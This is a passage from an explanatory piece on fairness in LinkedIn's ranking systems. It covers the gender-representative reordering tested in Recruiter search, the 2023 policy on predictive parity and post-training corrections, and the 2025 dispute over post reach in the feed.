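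The study tested reordering rather than fairness training. Employers see only the list, so a trained ranker that produced the same order should have the same effect. But a lower exposure penalty during training doesn't guarantee that the order will change in this way, and the experiment can't show what effect a small improvement in a benchmark score would have.

### LinkedIn's talent search

In 2018, LinkedIn tested the same algorithm for three weeks with hundreds of thousands of users of LinkedIn Recruiter, a service for finding job candidates (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019, *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*). A random half saw the ordinary ranking, and the other half saw a version reordered to take gender into account.

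The target for each search was the gender split among the people who met the recruiter's criteria, not equal numbers of men and women. If 20% of the qualified candidates were women, the top ten would include two women and the top 25 would include five.

| Measure | Ordinary ranking | Reordered ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Skew against the most disadvantaged gender in the top 100 (0 is best) | −0.259 | −0.011 |
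| Messages sent to candidates | – | Within 1% of the ordinary ranking |
| Messages accepted by candidates | – | Within 1% of the ordinary ranking |

The skew is calculated like the MaxSkew score for CLIP, but for the gender furthest below its target share. On average, that gender's representation rose from about 77% of its target share to 99%. Neither message count changed significantly, and LinkedIn extended the reordering to all Recruiter users worldwide.

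This is strong evidence that a ranking of people can become more representative without a noticeable loss for its users. Recruiters' behaviour tests usefulness more directly than the sparse relevance labels in MS MARCO. But Geyik and colleagues don't report whether women received more messages or jobs. The total number of messages could stay the same whether recruiters contacted more women and fewer men or the same people as before.

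The experiment also does not show that training for fairness would have worked just as well. Geyik and colleagues chose reordering because it works with any ranking model and can run as a separate service. LinkedIn also applied other rules after ranking, such as removing candidates who already worked at the recruiter's company. These rules can change the balance of a list, so it is safer to correct the balance after they have run. Geyik and colleagues add that fairness training could complement this final step.

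### LinkedIn's later disclosures

*Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) sets out a broader policy that treats representative results as only one part of fairness. Models that allocate scarce opportunities must also satisfy predictive parity, which means that a given score must predict the same outcome for every group. Suppose a model gives 100 men and 100 women a score of 0.30 for the chance of forming a connection. If 30 of the men and 36 of the women connect, the model underrates the women.

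LinkedIn found a gap in this direction in "People Also Viewed", which recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. Correcting it would move underrated women up the list but wouldn't guarantee women any particular share of the results. The researchers acknowledge that predictive parity can preserve existing inequalities. They treat efforts to change representation, including reordering recruiter searches, as a separate matter of product design.

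Under the policy, engineers first look for the cause of a gap and try to fix it without demographic data. If that fails, they may use such data, and they generally prefer corrections made after training because these are easier to interpret and account for. For "People Also Viewed", they evaluated methods that add fairness constraints during training but chose a correction that uses members' gender.

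The policy also rules out using deliberately noisy group labels to correct scores. LinkedIn may use such labels to measure fairness across a group while protecting privacy, because it can account for the known noise. But if it used them to correct scores, every wrong label would change an individual member's score for the wrong reason.

In late 2025, LinkedIn faced complaints about a different ranker, which orders posts in its feed. Some women reported that their posts reached more people after they listed themselves as men. Sakshi Jain, who co-wrote the 2023 policy, replied that LinkedIn's systems don't use age, race or gender to decide which posts members see, The Independent reported. Jain also argued that a difference in reach between two posts doesn't by itself show bias, according to Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn's algorithm promote male profiles over female?*.

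Both statements could be true of a ranker that disadvantages women. The feed also uses signals such as industry and seniority, which can correlate with gender. Individual before-and-after comparisons can't settle the question either, because a post's reach varies with its timing and content. A convincing test would randomly vary the listed gender across many otherwise similar accounts and posts, or compare how well the ranker's scores predict engagement for men and women.

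None of these LinkedIn disclosures reports an adversarial or bias-aware training loss in a live service.
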